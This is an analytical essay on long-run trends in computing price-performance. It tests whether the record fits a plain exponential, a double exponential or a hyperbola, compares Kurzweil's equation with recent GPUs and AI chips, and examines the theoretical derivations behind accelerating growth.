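Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, found that standard fitting methods tend to put the ceiling too low, even when the data cover 30% of the curve, and that the estimates vary widely. Wagenvoort studied how widely technologies such as solar panels and electric cars are adopted, but the difficulty comes from the shape of the curve, so it should also affect fits to price-performance. Someone who fits an S-curve to computing price-performance is therefore likely to predict that improvement will level off earlier than it will.

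### Forecasts with a cap

A forecaster who can't estimate a ceiling from the data can take one from physics or engineering and combine it with an exponential. The simplest version extends the recent trend until it reaches the ceiling and then holds it flat. A logistic curve with the same initial growth rate and ceiling levels off gradually.

A 2020 report on "biological anchors" by the researcher Ajeya Cotra used a capped price trend to forecast when AI with a transformative effect on society would become affordable to train. The report combined an estimate of the computation required with forecasts of hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending. In its central scenario, the price of computation halved about every 2.5 years and levelled off after falling by about six orders of magnitude.

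The table shows how much price-performance would grow with that doubling time under different ceilings. The capped versions use logistic curves.

| Years ahead | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 times the present level | Ceiling of 1 million times the present level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 20 | 256 | 204 | 256 |
| 30 | 4,100 | 804 | 4,080 |
| 50 | 1.05 million | 999 | 512,000 |
| 75 | 1.07 billion | 1,000 | 999,000 |

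Over ten years, even the lower ceiling makes almost no difference. The assumed growth rate matters far more. A doubling time of 0.93 years, which moridinamael's fit gave for 2023, would produce a gain of about 1,700 instead of 16. Over fifty years, the ceiling matters more than the growth rate, and the two ceilings give answers that differ by a factor of about 500. Someone who objects to a forecast for 2035 because transistors can't shrink forever needs to show that the limit is close, within a factor of perhaps a hundred. The same objection to a forecast for 2100 needs much less support.

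Both of Cotra's hardware numbers were judgements. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra spent most of the effort on the computation required and relatively little on the price forecast. Epoch AI's later *Direct approach interactive model* has a similar structure but lets users change the main components, so they can easily see how much a forecast depends on each.

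Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, concludes that most of the assumptions Cotra's contemporaries challenged have held up, but that the headline forecast of human-level AI around the 2050s now looks too late. That error is not evidence for or against the hardware ceiling. At one halving every 2.5 years, the price of computation would have fallen only about fivefold in the six years after Cotra's report, so a cap at a millionfold would have had no measurable effect.

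## Whether the twentieth-century record favours a double exponential

A forecaster who uses a plain exponential, capped or not, assumes a constant growth rate until something interrupts it. In 2011, Nagy and colleagues tested that assumption on six long data series about information technology. They rejected the plain exponential in every series but could not tell which of three accelerating curves, including Kurzweil's double exponential, should replace it.

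### The test of the plain exponential

Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee compiled the data in 2006. The six series cover storing information, transmitting it and calculating with it, with one measure of performance and one of performance per dollar for each. For calculation, these are MIPS and MIPS per dollar, which is the measure of price-performance. The machines range from mechanical calculators to personal computers and supercomputers. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century.

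Koh and Magee fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series and concluded that all six trends were roughly exponential. Their method assumes that one machine's distance from the line does not help predict the next machine's. Nagy and colleagues checked the distances and found that both this assumption and the assumption of a straight line failed. Machines from neighbouring years often share a technology, so several machines above the line may amount to only one piece of evidence.

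Nagy and colleagues therefore let the errors be correlated. In their model, the errors of two machines from years t and t′ have covariance σ² exp(−|t − t′|/ρ), where σ² is the variance of a single error. The correlation falls as the gap between the two years grows, and is about 37% when the gap is ρ years.

They then fitted the hyperbolic formula, ln y = (1/λ) ln(1 + λ(α + βt)), and estimated λ from the data. A λ of zero means exponential growth, a negative λ means hyperbolic growth, and a positive λ means growth slower than exponential. The doubling time changes by 0.693λ years each year, so if λ were −0.05, it would shorten by about 13 days a year.

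The estimate of λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series. The formula could equally have fitted a slowdown, so this is good evidence of acceleration. Each fitted hyperbola becomes infinite at the date −(α + 1/λ)/β, but the error bars were too wide for these dates to be meaningful.

### Four curves compared

A hyperbola is only one way to accelerate. Nagy and colleagues also fitted a double exponential and a piecewise exponential with one break, and compared them with the hyperbola and the plain exponential. A curve with more adjustable constants, or parameters, can follow any data more closely, so they scored the curves by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises each parameter:

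BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the fitted curve. A lower score is better. The exponential has four parameters, two of which describe the errors. The hyperbola and the double exponential have five, and the two-piece exponential has six. An extra parameter improves the score only if it multiplies the likelihood by more than √n, which is about 5.5 for 30 machines.

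The two-piece exponential scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, including both on computing; the exception was transmission speed. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four of the six. Those two curves have the same number of parameters and so incur the same penalty, which means the hyperbola fitted those four series more closely. But Nagy and colleagues considered the differences "much too small" to rank the accelerating curves. A different criterion with a lighter penalty gave similar results.

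They also compared the plain exponential with the two-piece version, using a likelihood ratio test, and rejected the plain one in all six series. That test probably overstates the case for a break, because the break year has no meaning under a plain exponential and the fitting procedure can search the whole period for the year that most improves the fit. The test on λ does not have this problem, so the evidence for acceleration doesn't depend on the break.

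Kurzweil's equation shows why the accelerating curves are hard to tell apart. A hyperbola that passes through the equation's values for 1900, 1950 and 2000 stays within a factor of two of it for the whole century, and the prices of early machines are at least that uncertain. But by 2023 the hyperbola is about 2,200 times higher than Kurzweil's curve, and it becomes infinite in 2039.

### Acceleration without a double exponential

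The evidence that growth accelerated during the century is much stronger than the evidence that it followed a double exponential. Nagy and colleagues assumed that deviations from the trend fade. If computing follows a random walk instead, a chance run of large gains late in the century could look like acceleration, but the evidence for acceleration holds even under that assumption.

In Kurzweil's equation, the logarithm of price-performance rises by 0.23 a year from 1900 to 1950 and by 0.43 a year from 1950 to 2000. A rough calculation suggests that this increase of 0.20 in the growth rate is hard to attribute to chance. Suppose that computing had yearly shocks as large as those in transistor prices, for which Farmer and Lafond give a standard deviation of 0.24 on a logarithmic scale. The difference in average growth between the two half-centuries would then have a standard deviation of about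 0.05 a year, or 0.07 if shocks in neighbouring years tend to be similar. The increase is therefore three to four standard deviations.

The same calculation is less conclusive about the shape of the acceleration. The equation's growth rates for successive quarter-centuries are 0.20, 0.27, 0.36 and 0.50 a year. Each rise is only one to two standard deviations, even assuming the shocks are uncorrelated. A steady increase in the growth rate would be hard to distinguish from one or two sudden jumps in data this noisy.

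The three growth periods that Jim Gray described in *What Next?* illustrate such jumps. Suppose price-performance starts at 1 in 1900 and doubles every seven years until 1955, every 2.3 years until 1985, and every year after that. On a logarithmic chart, this series is three straight lines that look from a distance like a smooth upward curve. The table compares it with a double exponential that matches its values in 1900, 1950 and 2000.

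| Year | Three exponentials in succession | Double exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1 | 1 |
| 1925 | 12 | 5 |
| 1950 | 141 | 141 |
| 1975 | 96,000 | 107,000 |
| 1985 | 2.0 million | 7.5 million |
| 2000 | 64 billion | 64 billion |
| 2020, if yearly doubling continues | 6.7 × 10^16 | 2.5 × 10^19 |

The double exponential stays within a factor of four of actual price-performance over a century in which price-performance grows 64-billion-fold. By 2000 the growth rate had been constant for fifteen years, but an observer at the time could easily conclude that the rate was rising exponentially. By 2020 the double exponential would be about 370 times too high.

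This does not prove that computing advanced in jumps. In a later paper, quoted in Artir's *No great technological stagnation* (2016), Koh and Magee argued that progress in information and energy technology had been too continuous to fit the idea of distinct revolutionary periods. Nagy and colleagues also decline to treat their estimated break years as technological revolutions, although Nordhaus treated the wartime break as one. They repeat Jurvetson's warning that an analyst who picks the segments by eye can tell almost any story, so they let the computer choose the break.

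They also did not expect the two-piece curve to forecast well, despite its good scores, because a growth rate that has changed once can change again. The double exponential came third in what they called a very close race, and they did not rule out that it would predict best.

The history of the world economy can also be read either as accelerating growth or as a sequence of exponentials. A commenter on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* thought that David Roodman's accelerating model of economic output had a larger dataset and better theory behind it than the case for accelerating growth in computing. But *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes world output since two million BC with three exponentials that dominate in turn.

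### The few machines before 1940

The evidence for a bend comes disproportionately from the oldest machines. A straight line fitted to Kurzweil's equation from 1900 to 2000 typically differs from it by a factor of 4.3, but one fitted from 1940 to 2000 typically differs by a factor of only 1.9. Even a perfect double exponential would therefore bend so little after 1940 that ordinary scatter among machines could hide it.

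The prewar values also have a large effect on the forecast. Slower early growth makes a fitted double exponential bend more sharply, so it predicts faster growth later. If the correct value for 1900 were ten times higher than the equation's, and the values for 1950 and 2000 stayed the same, the predicted value for 2023 would rise by a factor of 12. If the 1900 value were ten times lower, the prediction would fall by a factor of six.

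Nordhaus's record is a more extreme case because it shows almost no progress before the war. If Kurzweil's values from 1940 onward are right but price-performance grew at Nordhaus's slow rate from 1900 to 1940, a double exponential through the values for 1900, 1950 and 2000 would give 7 × 10^24 calculations per second per $1,000 in 2023. That is over 600 million times what Kurzweil's equation gives. Anyone who accepts Nordhaus's prewar figures therefore has a strong reason to prefer a break in the growth rate to a smooth double exponential.

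### Counting only the record-setters

Nagy and colleagues kept only record-holders because their data are incomplete, and this spared them from tracking every computer on sale. Kurzweil's chart follows a similar principle. Jurvetson's *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) describes each dot on the chart as an attempt to build the best computer possible with the tools of the day.

The record can rise just because there are more machines to choose from. Suppose the machines of a given year scatter around the typical one with a standard deviation, on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to a factor of three. The better of two machines would then be about 1.9 times as good as the typical one, and the best of a hundred would be about 16 times as good. If the market grew from two machines to a hundred, the record would rise by a factor of about eight without any improvement in the typical machine.

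The effect amounts to only three doublings, a small part of the century's growth, and it doesn't always exaggerate the bend in the curve. If the number of machines grew mainly before 1950, the effect would make early growth look faster and flatten the curve, but if it grew mainly afterwards, the curve would bend more. The effect is too small to account for the acceleration, but larger than the difference between a hyperbola and a double exponential over the same century.

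A series that includes only record-setting machines also hides stagnation. It can't fall, and if no new machine beats the record for five years, those years contribute no data points. This matters most at the end of the series, where a recent slowdown would appear as missing data instead of a flat line.

### Where the data stop

The series that Nagy and colleagues used typically run to 2005, and Kurzweil's to about 2000, according to the blog post *Going Beyond Moore's Law* (2011). Both end soon after the decade from 1985 to 1995, when the cost of computing fell fastest in Nordhaus's record. A curve fitted to data that end near a peak in the growth rate will tend to accelerate, because the data leave out the slower years that follow.

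A commenter on moridinamael's post asked how the curve would do in a backtest, where it is fitted only to early data and its forecasts are compared with what came next. The invented series based on Gray's periods shows how much the stopping date can matter. A double exponential through its values for 1900, mid-1942 and 1985 would predict a value for 2000 that is about 50 times too low. When the curve is fitted to data up to 2000, its forecast for 2020 is 370 times too high. The errors go in opposite directions because the formula does not capture when the growth rate will jump or stop jumping.

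Nagy and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their curves are simplified descriptions of past performance and may not predict the future. They scored each curve on the same data they fitted it to, and they warn that such fits are unreliable even with a penalty for extra parameters. In an appendix, they suggest that the timing of inventions could explain the hyperbolic form, but they did not test this separately.

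### Later studies

In 2014, Muehlhauser and Rieber extended Koh and Magee's MIPS-per-dollar series with more recent processors. They chose that series because they couldn't find the sources for a newer version of Kurzweil's chart. They described the inflation-adjusted result as a continuing exponential but reported no comparison with accelerating curves.

In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016) fitted exponentials to 28 fields of technology. In every field, a straight line explained more than 70% of the variation in the logarithm of performance (an r² above 0.7). This is weak evidence for constant growth, because a straight line can also fit a gently curved trend closely. If every machine lay exactly on Kurzweil's double exponential from 1900 to 2000, a straight line would still have an r² of about 0.98. Magee and colleagues note that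 even their best fits are imperfect, and treat the exponential as a foundation for more complex curves that are nearly exponential.

The 2011 paper mentioned a further study that would test forecasts on data held back from the fit. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) published such a study, comparing six proposed laws of progress on the past costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law made the best forecasts, and a plain exponential was nearly as accurate. The six laws included neither the double exponential nor the hyperbola, so the study did not show which accelerating curve predicts best.

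The closest later parallel to the 2011 comparison is Kott, Perconti and Leslie's *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), which covers more than 120 infantry weapons, from medieval bows to assault rifles. It combines muzzle velocity, range, projectile mass and rate of fire into one index, and fits five curves to the index's growth since about 1200. For each curve, it calculates a BIC score and the average percentage error of forecasts that use only the data available in 1800 or 1900.

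| Curve | BIC (lower is better) | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | −303 | 13.3% |
| Quadratic exponential | −326 | 11.2% |
| Cubic exponential | −315 | 17.9% |
| Double exponential | −318 | 11.4% |
| Piecewise exponential, break in 1832 | −334 | 15.3% |

In the quadratic exponential, the growth rate rises by the same amount each year, whereas in the double exponential it rises by the same percentage. The two curves fit equally well, with an r² of 0.955 for both, so the quadratic exponential's better BIC score probably comes from having one parameter fewer. Kott and colleagues preferred it overall. The piecewise curve had the best BIC score but the second-worst forecasts, as Nagy and colleagues had expected of such curves.

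The double exponential did better here than in the 2011 study, and its forecasts were almost as good as the best. But Kott and colleagues chose the index weights separately for each curve to make that curve fit, which makes all five fits look better than they are. The quadratic curve's success also suggests that the growth rate for computing could rise steadily but not exponentially, an alternative the 2011 comparison left out.

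## How the curve has fared since 2005

Nagy and colleagues scored each curve on the data they had fitted it to. Hardware sold since 2005 is a harder test for Kurzweil's equation, because he published it before that hardware existed. For 2023, the equation gives 1.1 × 10^16 calculations per second per $1,000.

### The equation against later machines

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* presented AMD's RX 7600 as fitting the curve. The card performs about 21.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second and cost $269.99, so $1,000 bought 8 × 10^13 operations per second. That is 1/135 of what the equation gives for 2023. The curve reached that level in 2016, about seven years before the card did.

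Inflation explains a small part of the gap. Kurzweil used constant dollars, and a dollar in 2000 bought about as much as $1.77 did in 2023. If the equation uses year-2000 dollars, the gap falls from a factor of 135 to a factor of 76.

Kurzweil's later data show a similar shortfall. In Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, a 2024 interview, he said the latest machine on his chart, a Google computer, performed 130 billion calculations per second per constant dollar. On Science Friday, he gave the figure as 135 billion. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay on his forecasts, identifies the machine as Google's TPU v5e and notes that it fell two orders of magnitude short of the prediction. At 130 billion per dollar, $1,000 buys 1.3 × 10^14 calculations per second, 1/83 of the equation's value. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, Kurzweil also mentioned a newer Nvidia chip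 at half a trillion per dollar, about 1/20 of the curve's value for 2023.

Most of this gap opened after 2005. Kurzweil reports an 11,200-fold gain since then, which puts his 2005 machine at about 1.2 × 10^10 calculations per second per $1,000, in 2023 dollars. The equation gives 4.9 × 10^10 for 2005, so hardware was then at about a quarter of the curve's value, or between a third and a half in 2000 dollars. Over the next 18 years, the equation implies a 220,000-fold gain, about 20 times what Kurzweil reports.

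Newer chips are no closer to the curve. Epoch AI rates AI chips in bit-operations per second, the measure Jim Gray used, so dividing by eight gives an 8-bit equivalent. The table compares the equation with two chips from Epoch's dataset and a projection for the average AI chip at the end of 2026.

| Hardware | Operations per second per $1,000 | Kurzweil's equation | Shortfall | Shortfall in dollars of 2000 |
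|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 7600, 32-bit, 2023 | 8.0 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 135 times | 76 times |
| Google TPU v5e, Kurzweil's figure, 2023 | 1.3 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 83 times | 47 times |
| Nvidia GB300, 8-bit equivalent, 2025 | 1.8 × 10^14 | 5.0 × 10^16 | 280 times | 150 times |
| Google TPU v6e, 8-bit equivalent, 2025 | 4.5 × 10^14 | 5.0 × 10^16 | 110 times | 59 times |
| Average AI chip, 8-bit equivalent, end of 2026 (projected) | 2.6 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 420 times | 220 times |

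The TPU v6e looks better partly because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit margin. The projection assumes that price-performance kept growing at 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025.

### The forecast for 2030

Kurzweil's equation implies a 260-fold gain between 2023 and 2030, when $1,000 would buy 2.8 × 10^18 calculations per second. It reaches a thousandfold gain about a year and a half later, in 2031. In a post, moridinamael also gave a thousandfold gain, estimated by eye from the chart.

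Both multiples are based on the assumption that hardware was on the curve in 2023. For $1,000 to buy the computing power the equation gives for 2030, price-performance would have to rise 35,000-fold from the level of the RX 7600.

Some evidence is now available on the pace since 2023. Growth of 49% a year gives a 3.3-fold gain in three years. Over the same period, moridinamael's exponential forecast of a tenfold gain by 2030 implies a 2.7-fold gain, the equation implies about tenfold, and a thousandfold gain by 2030 implies 19-fold. If growth continued at 49% a year, the gain by 2030 would be about 16-fold. To go from 3.3-fold in 2026 to 260-fold in 2030, price-performance would have to triple every year. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI tracks the average AI chip, while moridinamael chose a card that was especially good value.

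At the same growth rate, price-performance starting from the TPU v6e's level in 2025 would reach 10^16 operations per second per $1,000 around 2033, ten years after Kurzweil's date, and about 10^18 in 2045. *Halfway to the Singularity* describes 10^15 to 10^16 as much more likely for 2045, which would require progress to slow sharply from its current pace. The equation gives 2.4 × 10^24 for that year, more than a million times higher than even the constant-growth projection.

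### Measured growth rates

*2017 trend in the cost of computing* (AI Impacts, 2017) gave an early sign of slower growth. AI Impacts collected launch prices and peak 32-bit speeds for graphics processors (GPUs), which were then the cheapest source of computation. The best price-performance was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the previous quarter-century. A second dataset, built from archived scores on the Passmark benchmark, showed tenfold growth every 12 years. To avoid outliers, AI Impacts used the 95th percentile of Passmark's list of best-value cards instead of the top card.

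The levels in these datasets are less reliable than the growth rates. Grace (2017), who summarised the investigation, found conflicting figures throughout. Some of the hardware was much cheaper than past trends implied, even though its price was falling more slowly than before. Grace suspected that the older and newer series measured performance differently.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's work to 2022 with a more consistent measure, the SPEC benchmarks, which time real programs instead of adding up peak operations. A speed score measures how fast a machine finishes one task, and a rate score how many tasks it completes in a given time, so chips with many cores do better on it. Coyle and Hampton linked three generations of the benchmark through machines that appear in more than one, and matched the scores to processors' release prices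 in 2021 dollars.

They then fitted a trend whose slope could change in 2005 and 2015. They chose 2005 because by then shrinking transistors no longer held down a chip's power consumption, and 2015 mainly to space the breaks evenly. The data therefore show that growth slowed, but not exactly when the second slowdown began.

Coyle and Hampton report their growth rates as percentages, but the figures are changes in base-10 logarithms. For example, their 8.1 for GPUs after 2015 means 21% more computation per dollar each year. The table converts their results to doubling times in years.

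| Hardware and measure | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors, whole-number programs, rate | 1.2 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Processors, floating-point programs, rate | 1.2 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| Processors, whole-number programs, speed | 2.7 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Processors, floating-point programs, speed | 1.9 | 3.6 | none: cost rose |
| GPUs, peak 32-bit speed | no data | 2.1 (from 2006) | 3.7 |
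| Kurzweil's equation | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Up to 2005, the rate scores grew exactly as fast as the equation predicts. After that, doubling times lengthened in the data instead of shortening as the equation predicts. Between 2006 and 2022, GPU price-performance rose about 70-fold on Coyle and Hampton's trend, compared with 56,000-fold on Kurzweil's curve.

Coyle and Hampton conclude that the fall in computing costs began to slow only in the mid-2010s. That fits the rate scores unadjusted for price, which kept growing at about the old pace until 2015. But their price-performance figures for processors also show a clear slowdown after 2005, which is statistically significant on three of the four benchmarks.

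The move from ordinary processors to GPUs offset some of this slowdown, but it is hard to say how much. Coyle and Hampton had no data on how much computing ran on each type of chip, so they estimated combined price-performance under different assumptions. It doubled every 3.6 years after 2015 if GPUs' share of computing reached 50% by 2022, but every 16 years if their share reached only 5%. They also tracked the price of renting Amazon's cloud computers, adjusted for performance. That price fell fastest around late 2013, when new competitors entered the British market, and has fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s.

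A former chip designer who commented on moridinamael's post found the same pattern in Wikipedia's list of the cheapest computing over time. Price-performance rose a hundredfold between 1997 and 2003. The next hundredfold gain took nine years, and the one after that took eleven, ending with the RX 7600. Those intervals correspond to doubling times of 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years.

The newest series covers sales of AI chips. It divides the total performance of all AI chips sold in each quarter since 2023 by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, so it doubled every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of charts updated in November 2026, still gives 49% as the current rate. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that 32-bit price-performance doubled every 2.1 years for GPUs used in machine learning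 and every 2.5 years for GPUs in general.

That growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, and then price-performance roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. The doubling time of about a year in the second half of the series is close to the equation's, but a longer comparison makes it unlikely that hardware has started to grow along Kurzweil's curve again. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016, a doubling time of 1.7 years. The equation implies a 770-fold gain over those nine years.

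The fastest measured growth is in Kurzweil's own data. He gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, which agrees with the 11,200-fold gain since 2005. The equation implies an average doubling time of twelve months over the same period.

### How number formats change the answer

The sixteen-month doubling time may also be too short, because the type of operation has changed. Kurzweil's figure for the TPU v5e is consistent with the chip's 8-bit speed and a price of about $3,000. If his 2005 machine performed 32-bit operations, weighting each operation by its number of bits would reduce the gain from 11,200-fold to 2,800-fold. The doubling time would then be nineteen months, about the average since 1939 in his data.

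Such differences can also reverse a ranking. Moridinamael's hardware table listed the general-purpose speed of Nvidia's RTX 4090 but the tensor-core speed of the H100, Nvidia's data-centre chip, apparently with skipped operations included. On those figures, the H100 looked 2.5 times better value than the RTX 4090, but the RTX 4090 is better value when both chips are measured the same way.

| Operations counted | RTX 4090, per $1,000 | H100, per $1,000 | RTX 4090's shortfall from the 2023 curve |
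|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, 32-bit | 5.2 × 10^13 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 208 times |
| Tensor cores, 16-bit | 2.1 × 10^14 | 3.2 × 10^13 | 52 times |
| Tensor cores, 8-bit | 4.1 × 10^14 | 6.5 × 10^13 | 26 times |
| Tensor cores, 8-bit, with skipped operations | 8.3 × 10^14 | 1.3 × 10^14 | 13 times |

The table's figures for the RTX 4090 span a factor of sixteen. Specialised circuits account for a factor of four, since the card's general-purpose speed is the same at 16 bits as at 32. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the speed, and skipping operations doubles it again, but only for neural networks whose zeros fall in the right pattern.

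Long-run studies differ in how they handle changing number formats. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speed throughout so that old and new cards are comparable, and notes that newer cards often support faster, less precise formats. Measuring only one format leaves out much of what designers have been working on. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that the 16-bit speed of AI hardware grew by 36% a year, and that tensor cores and formats designed for machine learning added further gains.

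Price-performance in an older number format can decline. AI Impacts found no progress in 64-bit price-performance over five years, and then a decline. Many of the GPUs it examined ran up to 32 times slower on 64-bit numbers or did not support them. AI Impacts concluded that designers were giving up 64-bit speed for 32-bit speed, and left the 64-bit data out of its estimate of the overall trend. A similar trade-off may partly explain why 32-bit GPU price-performance improved more slowly after 2015, as designers gave more of each chip to tensor cores.

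### Whether lower precision is progress

Lower precision is real progress for work that tolerates it. If a neural network gives equally good answers with 8-bit numbers, its owner gets more answers for the same money. These numbers also take up a quarter as much memory as 32-bit ones, which helps because moving data often limits a chip's speed. Epoch AI found that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write data, doubled only every 4.1 years, while computing speed doubled every 2.3 years.

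Some users who need high precision can also benefit. According to The Next Platform's *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant*, supercomputer users are starting to mix number formats and to emulate 64-bit arithmetic on low-precision circuits. Each emulated operation takes several simpler ones, so these users gain less than the peak figures suggest.

But a designer can halve the width of a number only a few times. The GB300 already has a 4-bit format, which leaves two more halvings before a number is a single bit. If each halving doubled the speed, both would provide less than two years of growth at the rate the equation predicts. The gain from tensor cores is also limited, because chips can switch to them only once.

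The 37-fold difference between the P100 and the GB300 is in bit-operations. The P100 is fastest with 16-bit numbers and the GB300 with 4-bit ones, so counting all operations equally, regardless of precision, would raise the gain to about 150-fold. That is still only a fifth of what the equation implies for the period.

### Whether any format puts hardware back on the curve

No consistent choice of number format closes the gap. With 32-bit operations, the RX 7600 was below the curve by a factor of 135 in 2023. With 8-bit operations on tensor cores, the RTX 4090 was below it by a factor of 26, or about 15 if prices are converted to 2000 dollars.

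Counting bits instead of operations, including the skipped operations, and using year-2000 dollars puts the RTX 4090 at 1.2 × 10^16, slightly above the equation's value. But the older machines would then need the same treatment. If those near the end of the twentieth century worked on 32-bit numbers, that part of the curve would move up by a factor of 32, and the RTX 4090 would again be about 30 times too low.

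Another possible defence of the curve is that Kurzweil's 2001 essay counted the simple calculations of neural networks from 2000 onward. If each 32-bit operation on the RX 7600 counted as 100 of these, the card would be within a factor of 1.4 of the curve. However, circuits built for such calculations have fallen far short of a hundredfold advantage per dollar. The RTX 4090's 8-bit tensor cores delivered about five times as many operations per dollar as the RX 7600 did at 32 bits, or ten times if skipped operations are included.

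A favourable conversion would also help only briefly, because it multiplies the price-performance of every later machine by the same factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged. In the mid-2020s, the equation rises about 2.2-fold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year. A machine exactly on the curve in 2023 would therefore fall behind by a factor of three within three years.

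## Whether any theory predicts a double exponential

A theory that explained why computing should follow a double exponential would give some reason to expect hardware to return to Kurzweil's curve. Kurzweil offers two derivations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, both of which put into equations his argument that better computers help engineers design the next ones.

### Resources that grow exponentially

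The first derivation starts with two quantities. V is price-performance, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to V:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge then grows as a single exponential at the constant rate c₁c₂, and so does price-performance.

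To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds the resources N that society devotes to computation, and assumes that they grow exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). Since V is computing power per dollar, NV is the total computing power that the money buys. Knowledge now grows in proportion to that total:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The growth rate of knowledge is therefore c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which itself rises exponentially. Integrating gives a double exponential:

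W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

The algebra is sound, but it implies that the growth rate of price-performance is proportional to N, the resources spent on computing. In Kurzweil's fitted equation, that growth rate rises by only 1.2% a year, so N should have grown by 1.2% a year too. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019 (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*), a growth rate of about 3.7% a year. If spending on computing had only kept pace with the economy, the growth rate of price-performance would double every 19 years, rather than every 57 as in Kurzweil's fit. Kurzweil gives no values for the constants, so the derivation supports the general shape of the curve but not his particular fit.

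Kurzweil calls the assumption that V is proportional to W conservative, because innovations tend to multiply each other's effects. For example, a better circuit and a better algorithm each multiply V by some factor. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) considered the case where every new piece of knowledge multiplies V, so that V = exp(W). If people add knowledge at a steady pace, V grows exponentially without feedback. If computers do the research at a rate proportional to V, the solution is V = −1/t, a hyperbola that becomes infinite at t = 0.

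Moravec considered V = exp(W) too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and tried weaker versions. Growth still became infinite with V = exp(√W), and even with V = W², but was exponential with V = W. Replacing Kurzweil's conservative assumption with a stronger one therefore gives growth that becomes infinite at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity, rather than a faster double exponential.

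### A logarithm in the feedback

Kurzweil's second derivation needs no outside resources. It assumes that

dW/dt = W + W ln W

If u = ln W, this becomes du/dt = 1 + u. If W starts at 1, the solution is u = e^t − 1, so W = exp(e^t − 1), another double exponential. Kurzweil writes exp(e^t), which differs only by a constant factor.

The logarithm represents a network effect. Kurzweil argues that a network such as the internet is worth about ln n to each of its n users, and so n ln n in total. He applies this to knowledge by analogy, without a separate measurement to support it. Under Bob Metcalfe's rival rule, a network is worth n², which Kurzweil thinks overstates the benefit. If knowledge followed Metcalfe's rule, dW/dt would be proportional to W² and growth would be hyperbolic.

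Slightly raising the power of the logarithmic term in a growth equation can turn a double exponential into singular growth, which becomes infinite in finite time. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, obtained a double exponential from dx/dt = x(1 + log x). Squaring the bracket changed the solution to exp(t/(1 − t)), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that raising the logarithm in a growth rate of A log A to any power above one has the same effect, and describes the functions between exponential and singular growth as a "narrow zone".

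Ord nonetheless finds A log A plausible if its two factors have different origins. For example, A could be the number of AI researchers, and weak spillovers between them could make each one's output proportional to log A. But Ord says growth could easily leave the zone if researchers duplicate each other's work or if ideas become harder to find.

Kurzweil rejects hyperbolic growth because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. That reason also counts against an unbounded double exponential, because finite resources imply some ceiling and a double exponential eventually exceeds any ceiling. If the ceiling were 10^40 calculations per second per $1,000, Kurzweil's equation would reach it around 2075, and the hyperbola that matches the equation over the twentieth century would reach it by 2039.

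A hyperbola reaches infinity in finite time, but Ord points out that it can still fit a process well until the process approaches some limit. Finite resources therefore give no reason to prefer the double exponential for the decades before that limit.

### How much depends on one exponent

Kurzweil's first derivation is a special case of a more general equation:

dW/dt = cN^λW^φ, with N = N₀e^(nt)

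Here λ measures how much additional resources help, and it is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects further progress. If φ is 1, the same effort always produces the same percentage improvement. If φ is below 1, that percentage shrinks as technology advances. Kurzweil assumes that both exponents equal 1.

For any φ other than 1, dividing by W^φ and integrating gives

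W^(1−φ) = W₀^(1−φ) + (1 − φ)cN₀^λ(e^(λnt) − 1)/(λn)

When φ is below 1, the right-hand side eventually grows at the rate λn. Raising both sides to the power 1/(1 − φ) shows that W grows exponentially at the rate λn/(1 − φ). When φ is above 1, the right-hand side falls and reaches zero at a finite date. The left-hand side is then a negative power of W, so W is infinite at that date. Only when φ equals 1 is the solution a double exponential:

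W = W₀ exp[cN₀^λ(e^(λnt) − 1)/(λn)]

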